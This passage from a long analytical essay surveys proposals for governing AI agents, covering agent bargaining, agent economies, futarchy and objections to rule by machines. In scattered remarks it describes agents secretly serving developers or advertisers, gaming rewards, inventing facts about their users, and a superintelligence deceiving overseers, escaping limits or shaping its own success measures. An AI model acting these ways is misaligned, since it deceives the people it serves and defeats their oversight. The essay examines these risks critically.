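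The state must also decide who starts with which right. He describes whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet as a "constitutional choice", which agents can make explicit but cannot make for us. He would start with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and change them through democratic politics. Agents might help by representing their principals in continuous deliberation or by lending principals' votes to people they trust on a subject. Such a state does much more than a minimal state, which could neither tax inflated property claims nor hold votes on noise. The proposal therefore moves many decisions out of government but relies on government for the ones that determine who pays whom.

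A government might also break its own promises. Krier takes this problem from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who observed that no outside court can enforce a bargain with those who hold political power. Krier replies that public prices would make seizures easier to see and automated audits would make corruption riskier. These measures would help only where voters or judges can already punish the abuses they reveal.

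Krier puts each agent under three layers of rules, each set within the limits of the one before. The first is the law. The second is the terms of service of the company that supplies the agent, which may refuse certain topics, and users who dislike the terms can go elsewhere. The third is the wishes of the agent's principal. The agent could bargain hard over a parking space but could not help with fraud, even if its principal wanted it to.

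### Money and loyalty

Rich people might buy better AI negotiators. Krier expects software to become so cheap that this hardly matters, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until then, governments could hand out vouchers for agents, much as Sweden does for schools. The vouchers would be generous for health care, legal help and voting, but would not cover trivial disputes, such as those over lawn ornaments. Alternatively, everyone could get an equal allowance of computing power to spend as they liked. Krier also expects agents to help poor people organise. If a factory wanted to emit more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a single price for agreeing to it.

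The comparison with phones may not hold. Shahidi and colleagues note that if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes of the transaction. A voucher gives a poor household a good negotiator but no more money to negotiate with.

An agent might also serve somebody other than its principal. Krier says the hardest part in practice is designing an agent that is mostly aligned with its user and showing that it is. He relies mainly on competition, expecting users to identify disloyal agents quickly and abandon them because switching will be very easy. But Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe developers, platforms and advertisers as "shadow principals", whose interests an agent may serve alongside its user's without the user being able to tell. Users won't abandon an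 agent for disloyalty they don't notice, and someone whose agent always picks a slightly worse insurance policy may never find out.

Readers who commented on the essay at Cosmos Institute, which published it, raised a related worry about cheating. One suggested that a person with a more powerful agent could deceive the payment system or bribe the enforcer. Krier's main safeguards are accounts that hold the money until both sides have done what they agreed, records of reputation and, if those fail, the courts. These safeguards leave the state responsible for stopping cheats, and it would need agents good enough to catch them.

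### New costs in place of old ones

Shahidi and colleagues study agents in consumer and labour markets and set superintelligence aside. They agree with Krier that agents can cut the costs of searching, negotiating and contracting. An agent doesn't tire of haggling as a person does, and it can run many negotiations at once and start them early, for example by discussing a summer 2027 rental in January 2026.

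Agents could also make better market rules practical. In a procedure called deferred acceptance, each job seeker applies to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and employers drop earlier applicants if better ones arrive. When the applications stop, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their final matches. The procedure needs long rankings that few people have the patience to write, but Shahidi and colleagues think agents could produce them from a description of what someone wants.

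How well this works depends on how complicated the person's wishes are. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer cares about schools, commuting, safety, light and much else. A delegate's small mistakes about each can add up. The kind of neighbourhood disputes Krier has in mind are more like buying a house than selling one.

Agents also cause congestion by making it easy to act. When an agent can write a tailored application in seconds, job seekers send far more of them, and employers struggle to pick out the people who really want the job. One of Krier's readers made the general point that some transaction costs are useful because bearing them shows how much a person cares. On Krier's street, an agent could likewise object to every passing truck without its principal spending any time or money. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to restore some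 transaction costs on purpose, for instance by charging for each post. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets website owners charge agents for visits.

Sellers will adapt as well. The internet mostly did not bring prices for the same product closer together, though many economists expected it to. Firms facing shrewder shoppers may make their prices harder to compare. If a consumer's agent reveals how much she wants something, the seller can charge her more, so the agent may do better to keep quiet. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect on welfare is an empirical question.

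They think the clearest conflict of interest comes from who supplies the agent. A "bring-your-own" agent works for its user across many sites. A "bowling-shoe" agent is supplied by the platform, as rented shoes are by a bowling alley. It may work more smoothly on that platform and have better data, but it can steer the user towards whatever suits the platform. Platforms have used lawsuits, technical rules and terms of service to keep outside agents away. The platforms argue that these agents extract data without paying to produce or secure it.

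In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on the chapter, David Rothschild expects consumers' own agents to win in the end. Today's agents click through websites designed for people, which he considers unsustainable because businesses have reason to block them. He expects later ones to deal directly with businesses' agents. But he warns that platforms could deliberately keep it difficult for agents to communicate with outsiders, to retain their customers and most of the gains. Some firms therefore profit from transaction costs, which Krier treats as a technical obstacle that nobody wants. The low switching costs that are supposed to keep agents loyal may never arrive unless regulators insist on them.

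Rothschild is more favourable to agents on other points. He thinks the fair comparison is with the person an agent would replace, who may not know exactly what she wants either, rather than with the nearly all-knowing ideal that critics often use. He also thinks large benefits could eventually come from huge numbers of transactions too small for humans to bother with, and Krier's street fees would be an example. But he distinguishes agents that present options from agents that complete purchases, because mistakes cost more once an agent can commit its principal's money.

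### A month in a California village

Hopes of this kind now guide some public research. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Alex Obadia (2026) describes a future in which many agents faithfully represent people and negotiate cheaply for them. Evidence is scarcer, and according to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), researchers have barely begun to study contracts that AI agents negotiate and carry out themselves.

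The closest thing to a field trial ran from 30 May to 27 June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary community in Healdsburg, California. Participants could claim a personal agent that read the community calendar, learned their interests and dealt with other people's agents. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* named Krier's essay as one of its inspirations.

Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports on 239 agents, which residents told about 505 things they wanted, from a co-founder to a buyer for a spare bottle of milk. A matching service found 9,688 possible connections, and the agents discussed which were worth pursuing. They proposed 572 to the people involved, and in 147 cases the two people began chatting. For these accepted connections, the agents negotiated for a median of 4.9 seconds, but the median time from finding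 a match to both people accepting was 20 hours. Because negotiation took agents so little time, people's time became the limit. After one talk, four or five people messaged the same resident asking to meet, and arranging the meetings became a chore.

Introducing two willing people is much easier than settling a conflict between them. Before the event, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that agents would start trading time slots, access to venues and support in community decisions. Cosmos Institute reports no such trades, but it describes agents using up a shared supply of computing credits while each served its own principal. Bargaining is supposed to solve externalities like this.

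The part of the trial that most resembled government, dividing a $10,000 community fund, did not use bargaining. Residents created 82 AI personas to represent them. In each of ten rounds, every participating persona estimated how much good extra money would do for each proposal, and an algorithm combined the estimates to allocate $1,000. The funded proposals included a sauna, a medical imaging study and a hat made from recycled fishing nets. One resident said their persona voted "pretty much how I would have", while another had to correct a vote. Cosmos Institute acknowledges that the residents never confirmed the final allocation, and says that people would need to be able to inspect, correct and withdraw such decisions when more was at stake.

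Agents also invented facts about the people they represented. *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, adds that one account on the agents' forum used several identities and that a dispute broke out over packaging the discussions for sale. If agents voted, an account with several identities would get extra votes.

Cosmos Institute, which reported the results, helped run the trial and also published Krier's essay. The participants were unusually keen on technology. Edge Esmeralda had predicted that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than people whose agents sat idle, but Cosmos Institute doesn't compare the two groups. The organisers promised a dataset and a formal report by September 2026 and a paper by October. None of these appears to have been published by late November, when Huxiu gave the same figures as Cosmos Institute. In the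 next trial, the organisers hope to compare decisions that people make themselves with decisions that agents make and people then approve.

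## The case for markets that answer to democratic government

Supporters of the third view think the role Krier leaves to the state matters at least as much as the bargaining. They want markets to handle most everyday allocation, and elected governments to correct the results and change the rules.

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib defend liberalism, by which they mean markets that a democracy governs in order to fix their failures. They argue that it is the best system even for a far future in which AI has transformed the economy, industry grows explosively and people settle in space. Their argument covers both order among agents and authority over people, because they ask how people and machines should live under shared institutions.

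### Old arguments under new conditions

Goldstein and Salib identify what each standard argument for markets or democracy assumes and ask whether that assumption would hold in the future. For example, one argument for markets is that they allocate goods efficiently, but they don't when a single seller dominates. Goldstein and Salib therefore ask whether AI or a race for resources in space would make dominance worse, and whether a democracy could still break up the firm, as the United States did with Standard Oil. They conclude that most of the arguments still hold and some become stronger.

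The test is comparative, so they would prefer liberalism even if it achieved only 10 per cent of the value physically possible, provided no other institutions would achieve more. A critic therefore has to offer a better alternative as well as point out flaws. But the method can miss dangers that the old arguments never had to consider, so a long list of surviving arguments is less reassuring than it looks.

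The division of labour between markets and government rests on an economic theorem that, under ideal conditions, trade can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome if people start with the right shares of wealth. If a poor household on the river can't outbid the factory for water, the government can give the household money and let the two trade, instead of banning the sale. Goldstein and Salib accept that markets will not redistribute wealth in this way by themselves. Markets weigh people's wants by what they can pay, although an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. In practice, the taxes that fund such transfers also change how much people work and invest, so governments cannot separate fairness from efficiency as neatly as the theorem implies.

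Supporters' main historical evidence is the failure of Karl Marx's prediction that industrial capitalism would push wages down and concentrate wealth until the system collapsed. Instead, democratic governments built welfare states, and wages rose far above their level in his time. This was a success for markets combined with democracy. However, workers in that period could also strike, and employers needed them. If machines did most of the work, people would have to rely on their votes alone, and we can't tell from the history of industrialisation how much votes would have achieved without strikes.

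### Why a leader who needs many supporters builds levees

Exchange has particular trouble providing public goods such as the river's levee. Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, to explain why democracies supply these goods. The theory assumes only that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone who has a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. In a democracy this coalition is just over half the voters, while a dictator may need only a few generals.

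Suppose the river town has 1,000 residents, all in the selectorate, and its leader has $1 million to spend. She can build a levee worth $5,000 to each resident or give the money to her supporters. If she needs only 10 supporters, she can pay them $100,000 each and they will prefer the cash, but if she needs 501, she can pay them just under $2,000 each and they will prefer the levee. With these figures, the levee becomes the better way to keep power once she needs more than 200 supporters, even if she is no kinder or better informed.

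The size of the coalition relative to the selectorate also matters. When a leader needs the support of 10 people out of 1,000, a supporter who defects to a rival is unlikely to be among the rival's 10, so the leader can keep that supporter loyal with smaller rewards.

Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why these incentives would weaken in a larger and richer society. But the theory explains why leaders favour goods that benefit many people, and those goods are not always the most valuable. If the levee protected only the 400 residents on low ground, it would still provide $2 million of benefits for $1 million. But it would please at most 400 voters, and an elected leader who needs 501 might win more support by handing out cash.

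### Promises, mistakes and disagreements

Democracy also offers a partial solution to Daron Acemoglu's problem that no outside court can hold rulers to their bargains. Goldstein and Salib take this solution from a model that he developed with James Robinson. Suppose that a rich elite sets taxes and that the poor can credibly threaten a revolution, but only in some years. In those years, the elite would promise the poor generous payments, but the poor expect the elite to cancel them once the threat passes, so they revolt while they can. If the elite instead gives everyone the vote, the typical voter sets taxes in quiet years as well. Taking the vote away would require a coup or very broad consent, so the poor have reason to believe that the payments will continue.

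This argument fails if the elite no longer has to fear a revolution. Goldstein and Salib reply that cheap and powerful weapons might make citizens more threatening to governments, and that the AI systems guarding a regime might have their own goals and want a share of the wealth. Neither reply is very comforting, because weapons that let ordinary people threaten a government also let them threaten one another, and AI guards that bargained with a ruler would be seeking a share for themselves, not for citizens.

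Democracies can also correct mistakes without bloodshed. Voters do not have to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to become more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict and dictators live longer. But it doesn't help with mistakes that a later government can't undo, such as the release of a deadly pathogen.

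They also argue that elections, legislatures and individual rights help groups with different values to compromise. They expect this to matter more when society includes enhanced humans and AI systems of many designs. Kavka's quarrelling angels would need procedures like these. Goldstein and Salib concede that one traditional argument for democracy gets weaker. The argument is that large electorates tend to choose correctly because they pool scattered knowledge, but voters would have less to add if technology made individual predictions very accurate.

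*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. It compares such a state to oil states that can ignore their people. Goldstein and Salib, who also respond to this paper, point out that oil states own the oil themselves and need few citizens to extract it. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would still depend on those citizens to pay taxes. Even if one company owned every system, they add, a majority could vote to tax it heavily. This reply assumes that the government would still obey the majority rather than the company that ran its economy, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

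### Voters that can be copied

Goldstein and Salib are less confident about how AI systems could take part in elections. A company could produce AI voters cheaply and tune their opinions, whereas people are expensive to raise and parents have little control over how their children vote.

Suppose the river town gives agents the vote and one company registers 1,001 copies of one agent. The town now has 2,001 voters, and the company's owner controls a majority of them. The leader now needs only her support instead of that of 501 residents, and can please her more with $1 million than with a levee worth $5,000 to her. Copying would therefore remove the leader's incentive to supply public goods, and the poor could no longer rely on the vote to protect their payments.

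Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies. The law could deny the vote to agents that only do what a principal wants, since the principal already has a vote. For agents with preferences of their own, it could cap the share of votes that all AI systems hold together, restrict copying, or require each copy to vary at random in its political views. It could also require developers to build in basic liberal values. Many of these rules would have to be in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them. Which remedy is best depends partly on whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally, a question Goldstein and Salib leave open.

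The remedies also have problems. Officials would have to distinguish an agent with its own preferences from one that a company had trained to say it has them. A government that decided what values its new voters must hold would be choosing part of the electorate it was supposed to answer to.

Copies of an agent do less harm in markets, where Goldstein and Salib think ordinary incentives can do much to control agents. If an agent faithfully serves a person, courts can control it by penalising that person. If an agent has its own goals, Goldstein and Salib would give it legal rights and duties so that it has something to lose.

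### An economy designed for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, consider what a well-governed market of agents might look like in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. They distinguish these economies by whether people design them or they simply emerge, and by how permeable they are, meaning how much they and the human economy can affect each other. They think we are heading for one that emerges by accident and is highly permeable.

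A crisis among agents could spread to everyone else before people had time to react. Tomašev and colleagues compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. One safeguard would be a special currency for agents, with regulators controlling how owners exchange it for ordinary money. Sealing the agents' economy off completely would make it useless to everyone outside it. No single company can decide how permeable that economy is. A firm that kept its own agents behind a barrier would lose business and provide little protection if its rivals did not do the same. Limits on the market are therefore a public good, which is a reason to want a government that can impose them.

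Within these limits, Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work. Every user would get the same amount of agent currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power and datasets. The result is fair if it passes Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits. Ana's agent buys computing time for 60 and keeps 40, while Ben's buys access to a medical dataset for 80 and keeps 20. The auction passes if neither would want to swap.

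Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even with equal budgets, a more capable agent might bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys. People without agents would need some other way to have their wishes counted. Equal shares also invite fraud, because someone with a thousand false identities could claim a thousand shares. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each claimant is a different human being, such as an iris scan or vouching by people already verified. The same check could help keep copied agents out of elections, but everyone would have to trust whoever ran it.

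Their other main proposal is to direct agent markets towards public goals. It draws on the economist Mariana Mazzucato's idea of a "mission economy", in which public bodies use markets to pursue aims such as tackling climate change. Agents could earn currency for useful contributions. If one agent solved a problem with help from three others, all four would share the credit.

Tomašev and colleagues admit mission-led policies have yet to succeed in many areas. Critics say such policies oversimplify their goals, rely too much on top-down direction and favour particular industries. Agents might also find ways to collect rewards without doing the work. For example, an agent paid for cleaner river water might take its samples upstream of a polluting factory. The proposal also assumes that society has already agreed on the mission through a suitable democratic process, so the market would help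 only to carry it out.

Oversight would have to work as fast as the agents do. In this design, AI overseers watch trades as they happen, automated systems can freeze accounts while they collect evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. Freezing an account is a command, so even this carefully designed market depends on an authority that does more than make offers. Tomašev and colleagues present designs rather than results, and they recommend small, supervised trials, such as one to allocate water in a farming district.

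Copyright may provide an earlier test. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between copyright holders and AI companies by April 2026, and note concerns that such deals leave out individual creators. They would like agents to negotiate access, credit and payment on creators' behalf. They expect these agents to coordinate badly, come into conflict and sometimes collude, so they would subject the agents to legal rules, technical protocols and institutional oversight.

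### Law before trade

All these schemes need agents that a court or regulator can identify. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that markets work well only where legal rules support them. Contract law lets people trade over long periods, and agency law lets them trade through representatives. Societies even had to create legal identity. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce a contract, and modern firms have to register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents have no comparable system, so the victim of a dishonest agent may have nobody to sue.

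Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to fix this. The first is a law requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and someone who tells an agent to make $1 million may foresee very little of what it does.

Alternatively, agents could become legal persons, as corporations are, and answer for their own actions. They would then need assets that a court could seize. If an agent with $10,000 caused $500,000 of damage, its victims would recover only 2 per cent of their losses. The law would therefore have to require agents to hold a minimum amount of assets, or carry insurance, before they could trade.

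Reputation systems also require difficult choices about records. A permanent blacklist discourages cheating, but it could ruin an agent that broke one contract by accident. Long records may send most of the business to a few agents with spotless histories, so it can be better to erase some records. And if agents can falsify their records, cooperation may break down.

Agents need informal norms as well as law. No contract covers every situation, so people fill the gaps with shared norms about what each side can reasonably expect. Hadfield and Koh ask how developers could build agents that can do the same. They also expect governments to consider licensing agents for fields such as law and finance. Licensing agents would be harder than regulating cars, which officials can judge by testing the finished product. To assess a leading AI model, officials also need to know about its data and training,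 which companies keep secret.

The argument shows that agents need enforceable rules more clearly than it shows that a democracy must write them. Hadfield and Koh themselves note that private clubs and records of past behaviour supported trade before the modern regulatory state. A defender of exchange alone could propose the same for agents, but such clubs would have the weakness that Miller and Drexler saw in blacklists, and copying makes it worse. The reasons for democratic control of such a system come from Goldstein and Salib's arguments about what rulers do when they need only a few supporters.

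### Voting on goals and betting on policies

Markets might also help governments choose laws. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system called futarchy, in which elected officials define a measure of national welfare and betting markets select the policies that would raise it most.

Governments can use pairs of conditional bets to inform a decision. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* gives the example of whether to move troops. Some bets show how likely traders think war is if the troops move, and others show how likely they think it is if the troops stay. Comparing the two estimates helps in deciding whether to move them.

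Suppose the river town's elected council adopts a welfare index that runs from 0 to 100. One contract pays $1 for each point on the index if the town builds the levee, and another pays the same if it does not. Traders get their money back on the contract whose condition is not met. If the first contract trades at $62 and the second at $57, traders expect the index to be 5 points higher with the levee, and the town must build it. Although the decision comes from a market, residents who disagree must still abide by it and pay taxes for the levee.

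In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that these prices reflect what tends to accompany a decision rather than what the decision causes. Suppose the levee would lower the index by 2 points, but officials have the final say and will build it only if a private audit finds the town's finances healthy. Without the levee, the index would be 70 with healthy finances and 50 with poor ones. The contracts should trade at $68 if the levee is built and $50 if it isn't, which makes a harmful levee look very beneficial. The gap comes entirely from what the decision would reveal about the audit.

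Hanson acknowledges the problem in *Decision Selection Bias* but considers it manageable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he replies that insiders should be allowed to trade and officials should announce when they will decide. If people who had seen a good audit could trade just before the decision, the prices should move to about $68 with the levee and $70 without it, and the town would reject the levee. Another solution is to make some decisions at random, because a lottery's result reveals nothing about the town's finances. This gives better estimates, but the town would occasionally have to adopt the worse policy.

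Even with these solutions, the system would still need people to oversee it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, which examines versions that use digital tokens, describes ways for someone to raise the market price linked to approval of their own proposal without creating matching value. Some of the defences require human reviewers to screen proposals, and the town would need a way to appoint those reviewers and remove any who abused their position.

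## Political objections to rule by machines

The three views so far mostly compare arrangements by how well they would work. The fourth view is that machines should not be in charge of people, even if these arrangements would work as well as their supporters claim. The public does not reliably share this view. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75 per cent in China, 40 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Britain.

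Lechterman also shows why the view is harder to defend than it seems. He imagines an "algocrat", a machine that has read everything people have digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to hand power to this machine if it governed better. Others value democracy because it does not rank some citizens above the rest, but the algocrat is not a fellow citizen and would claim no social privileges. Lechterman thinks self-determination may be a better reason to prefer democracy, because people could feel alienated from laws that did not come from their own agency. He admits that many might accept this loss in return for much less injustice.

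### Danaher's argument from opacity

An algocracy is a political system in which algorithms make or control public decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher also applies the word to systems in which algorithms only gather and organise what officials see, provided that this limits how people can take part. One of his examples is a tax office whose software picks people to audit. The software might wait for an official's request, act unless an official overrides it, or act alone. Keeping an official involved may change little, because she has no basis for overruling a recommendation whose reasons she cannot follow.

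Danaher's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate procedures for making public decisions must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits people's scope to do either.
3. Reliance on these systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

The first premise rests on a mixed view of legitimacy, in which both results and procedures count. If only results counted, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. A respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions could still be legitimate if only procedures counted. Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors a system uses. Knowing what the system is for is not enough, though they need not understand every line of code. Suppose software divides the river according to each user's consumption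 last year. If the town knows this, it can object that a flood had emptied half its houses that year, but it would not know to raise this objection if it had been told only that the software "minimises shortages".

To support the second premise, Danaher describes an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item on whatever shelf has room, so workers need the software to plot their route. They understand the purpose of the system, but no person could keep track of how it works. Danaher fears that public bodies will drift into the same position as they start with simple systems and add complex ones. Trade and government secrecy hide some algorithms. Others learn their own rules from data, and their programmers often cannot say exactly why they produce a given result. Most algorithms also run on top of other software written by many teams.

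This premise is about technology, which may change. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replies that Danaher's problem may be overestimated, because many systems use methods that people can follow, such as decision trees, which apply a series of simple questions, and because particular results from more complex systems can be explained in promising ways. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, doubts that such explanations give citizens much power. A counterfactual explanation, for example, identifies what would have changed the result, such as that a farm would have received water if it had planted ten fewer hectares. The farmer learns how to satisfy the rule but not whether it is fair. Pamuk argues that both counterfactuals and transparency leave people dependent on others, and she wants explanations that help the public to scrutinise power.

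Danaher also doubts that it would be right to resist all such systems. An algorithm that catches tax evaders helps fund public services, and it might be less biased than the officials it replaces, although its designers can build their own biases into it. He doubts that any single remedy for opacity, including human review, would be enough, but allows that several together might be. If he is right, opacity is a serious drawback to weigh against the benefits.

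### Volkov's reply

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher moves too quickly from opacity to illegitimacy. He agrees that opacity can take legitimacy away, but thinks it does so only because opaque government leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. Those obligations bind human rulers, but algorithms do not seem to be subject to them in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to algorithms with less force.

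A water commissioner who halves a farm's share and refuses to say why wrongs the farmer, because she owes him a reason. If a drought halves his share, he loses just as much, but no one owes him a reason. An algorithm is like the commissioner in some ways and like the weather in others, and Danaher's premises don't establish which likeness matters. Volkov thinks critics of algocracy still have to find new grounds for calling it illegitimate, ones that fit algorithms and not only human officials, though he does not conclude that it is legitimate.

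An obvious response is to place the obligations on the people behind the machine. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy in its own right. It draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argued that those who design and deploy such systems owe the public enough reasons to judge whether their government is legitimate. The commissioner would then owe the farmer an explanation even if she had bought software to make the decision and didn't understand it herself. This seems a good answer for the systems governments use today, because some office chose each of them. It is less good for a superintelligence that has managed the river for fifty years, when everyone who installed it is dead and nobody living could replace it, so Volkov's challenge is still open in that case.

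### Knowing best and being in charge

Danaher modeled his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument for epistocracy in steps: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers, or that an elite has them. Estlund instead attacks the step from knowing to ruling. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the step the "expert/boss fallacy."

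This objection doesn't depend on machines making mistakes, so better machines will not remove it. Estlund does think bosses can be legitimate. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he wrote that a majority bosses people too, and that "because I know best" is not a good enough reason to do so. Expertise could justify authority only if the claim to have it were acceptable to reasonable people, though not necessarily to everyone. He had argued in an earlier contribution to Cato Unbound (2006) that giving economists extra power fails this test, because some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best.

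Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. He has a point, since much depends on who counts as reasonable. But when the town outvotes a farmer, it can at least tell him that his vote counted as much as anyone's, which the machine cannot do.

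Jason Brennan, who argued alongside Freiman that just people would need no state, also defends epistocracy. In a post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016), he agrees with Estlund that it is a fallacy to infer authority from expertise. His sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but she has no right to force him to eat it. He rests his case instead on something closer to an "anti-authority" principle, roughly that incompetent people should not hold power over others. That principle may be grounds for disqualifying foolish voters, but not for giving their power to a machine.

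The best defense of rule by machines is that they might eventually pass Estlund's test. If a system had shared out the river well for thirty years, reasonable people might all come to accept its claim to expertise. Lebrun, in *The Artificial Voter*, starts from a similar thought and asks under what conditions AI systems should have votes, given that we already accept their decisions in aviation safety and medical diagnosis. The comparison is somewhat weak, because citizens can't opt out of a law the way a nervous passenger can take the train instead of flying. A system could also pass the test only if people were able to tell whether it had done well.

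### Kind masters

Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers treat freedom as the opposite of domination, which is being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. The usual example is a slave whose master is kind. The master may never give an order, but the slave still lives as he likes only because the master lets him. Similarly, a machine that controls a town's dams dominates the town if it could close the gates tomorrow and nobody could stop it, even if it has always supplied plenty of water. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI already in use and argues that its users can be unfree without anyone directly interfering with them.

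Republican theorists accept some kinds of interference. According to Pettit, a state can tax people without dominating them if they share control over those in power equally. Republicans therefore object to rule by a machine because nobody can hold it to account, and making its decisions more benevolent would not remove that objection.

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) considers the claim that even a friendly superintelligence would treat us as we treat our pets, and asks whether this would be so bad. Luck compares such a machine to God, since both would be far more benevolent, powerful and intelligent than we are. In *Super-AI* (Charles Sturt University), he says that if life under such a machine would be bad, it would not be because we had less freedom, provided that the right kind of agent had reduced it. Such an agent would give us as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability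 to interfere for good reasons.

Luck can specify that his agent is the right kind, but the town would have to judge this only from what the machine told it and how it had behaved so far, and a patient deceiver could make both look perfect.

A less ambitious answer compares machines with the officials people have now. A farmer whose water depends on an official's mood is already dominated. He might be freer if software applied a published rule that the official could not bend, as long as citizens controlled any changes to the rule. I find this persuasive for simple rules, but not for an agent that uses its own judgement, since the farmer would then depend on that judgement instead.

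### Judging a governor who knows more

Accountability requires someone who can tell good government from bad. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* divides accountability into information, justification and sanction, and observes that people who cannot understand a decision cannot effectively contest it. Without their complaints, which would act as "fire alarms", the faults in a system also go uncorrected.

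Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds. To test what happens without that assumption, he draws six requirements from political theory and AI safety and applies each to an existing body and then to a superintelligent authority.

| Requirement | Existing body | What Rost finds there | With a superintelligent authority |
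|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can people assess its reasons? | COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending | Trade secrecy hid a simple model; a Wisconsin court let judges use it, with warnings, but not as the deciding factor | People could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it |
| Accountability: must it answer for its actions? | Central banks | Legislators can check results, question the bank's leaders and replace them | All the checks weaken together |
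| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | A six-month limit held while society could enforce it | The agent would have to accept limits that it could escape |
| Non-domination: can people contest its power? | The European Commission | Courts, member states and the European Parliament can check it, though critics want more political contest | The gap in ability itself gives it unchecked power |
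| Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower bodies cannot? | The EU's "yellow card" | National parliaments can force a review of a proposal, but not its withdrawal | Each success is a reason to hand it more |
| Resilience: can the rest cope if it fails? | Financial regulation since 2008 | Reforms added safeguards but changed less than they seemed to | A single agent is a single point of failure |

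Central banks are the clearest example of the oversight that would be lost. Their staff know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, demand testimony and change the leadership. If the bank's published minutes are uninformative, the other checks still work. If three checks each miss a serious error one time in five, and they fail independently, all three miss it less than one time in a hundred. Rost worries that with a superintelligence, all three would depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work. If that ability fails one time in five, all three checks fail together one time in five, as often as a single check would.

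Rost tests a fairly favourable case, in which the authority has a limited mandate, people can override it and must renew it periodically, and it at least tries to do its job. He still finds that every version of the arrangement would fail four of the six requirements. Better institutions might repair two of these failures by guarding the limits of the mandate and using several agents that check one another. He thinks the other two, legitimacy and non-domination, would need new political theory, while accountability and corrigibility depend more on technical progress.

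Rost thinks the strongest argument for rule by a machine is that people can judge it by its results, just as patients who know nothing about surgery can still see who recovers. He replies that a superintelligence would understand the measures of success better than its overseers and could shape them. An agent that had to prevent shortages on the river might do so by draining the groundwater, and the overseers might praise it for years.

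Rost also answers the objection that a machine was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. He argues that the tests are not biased against machines, since existing bodies get mixed results on them too. This is only partly convincing, because he defines the machine as far beyond human ability and then finds that humans cannot follow its reasoning. He accepts that if better tools made that reasoning intelligible, its lack of legitimacy would become an engineering problem. He also concedes that several superintelligent agents checking one another might do better than the single one he examines, which is close to what defenders of market exchange propose.

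### Officials who can say no

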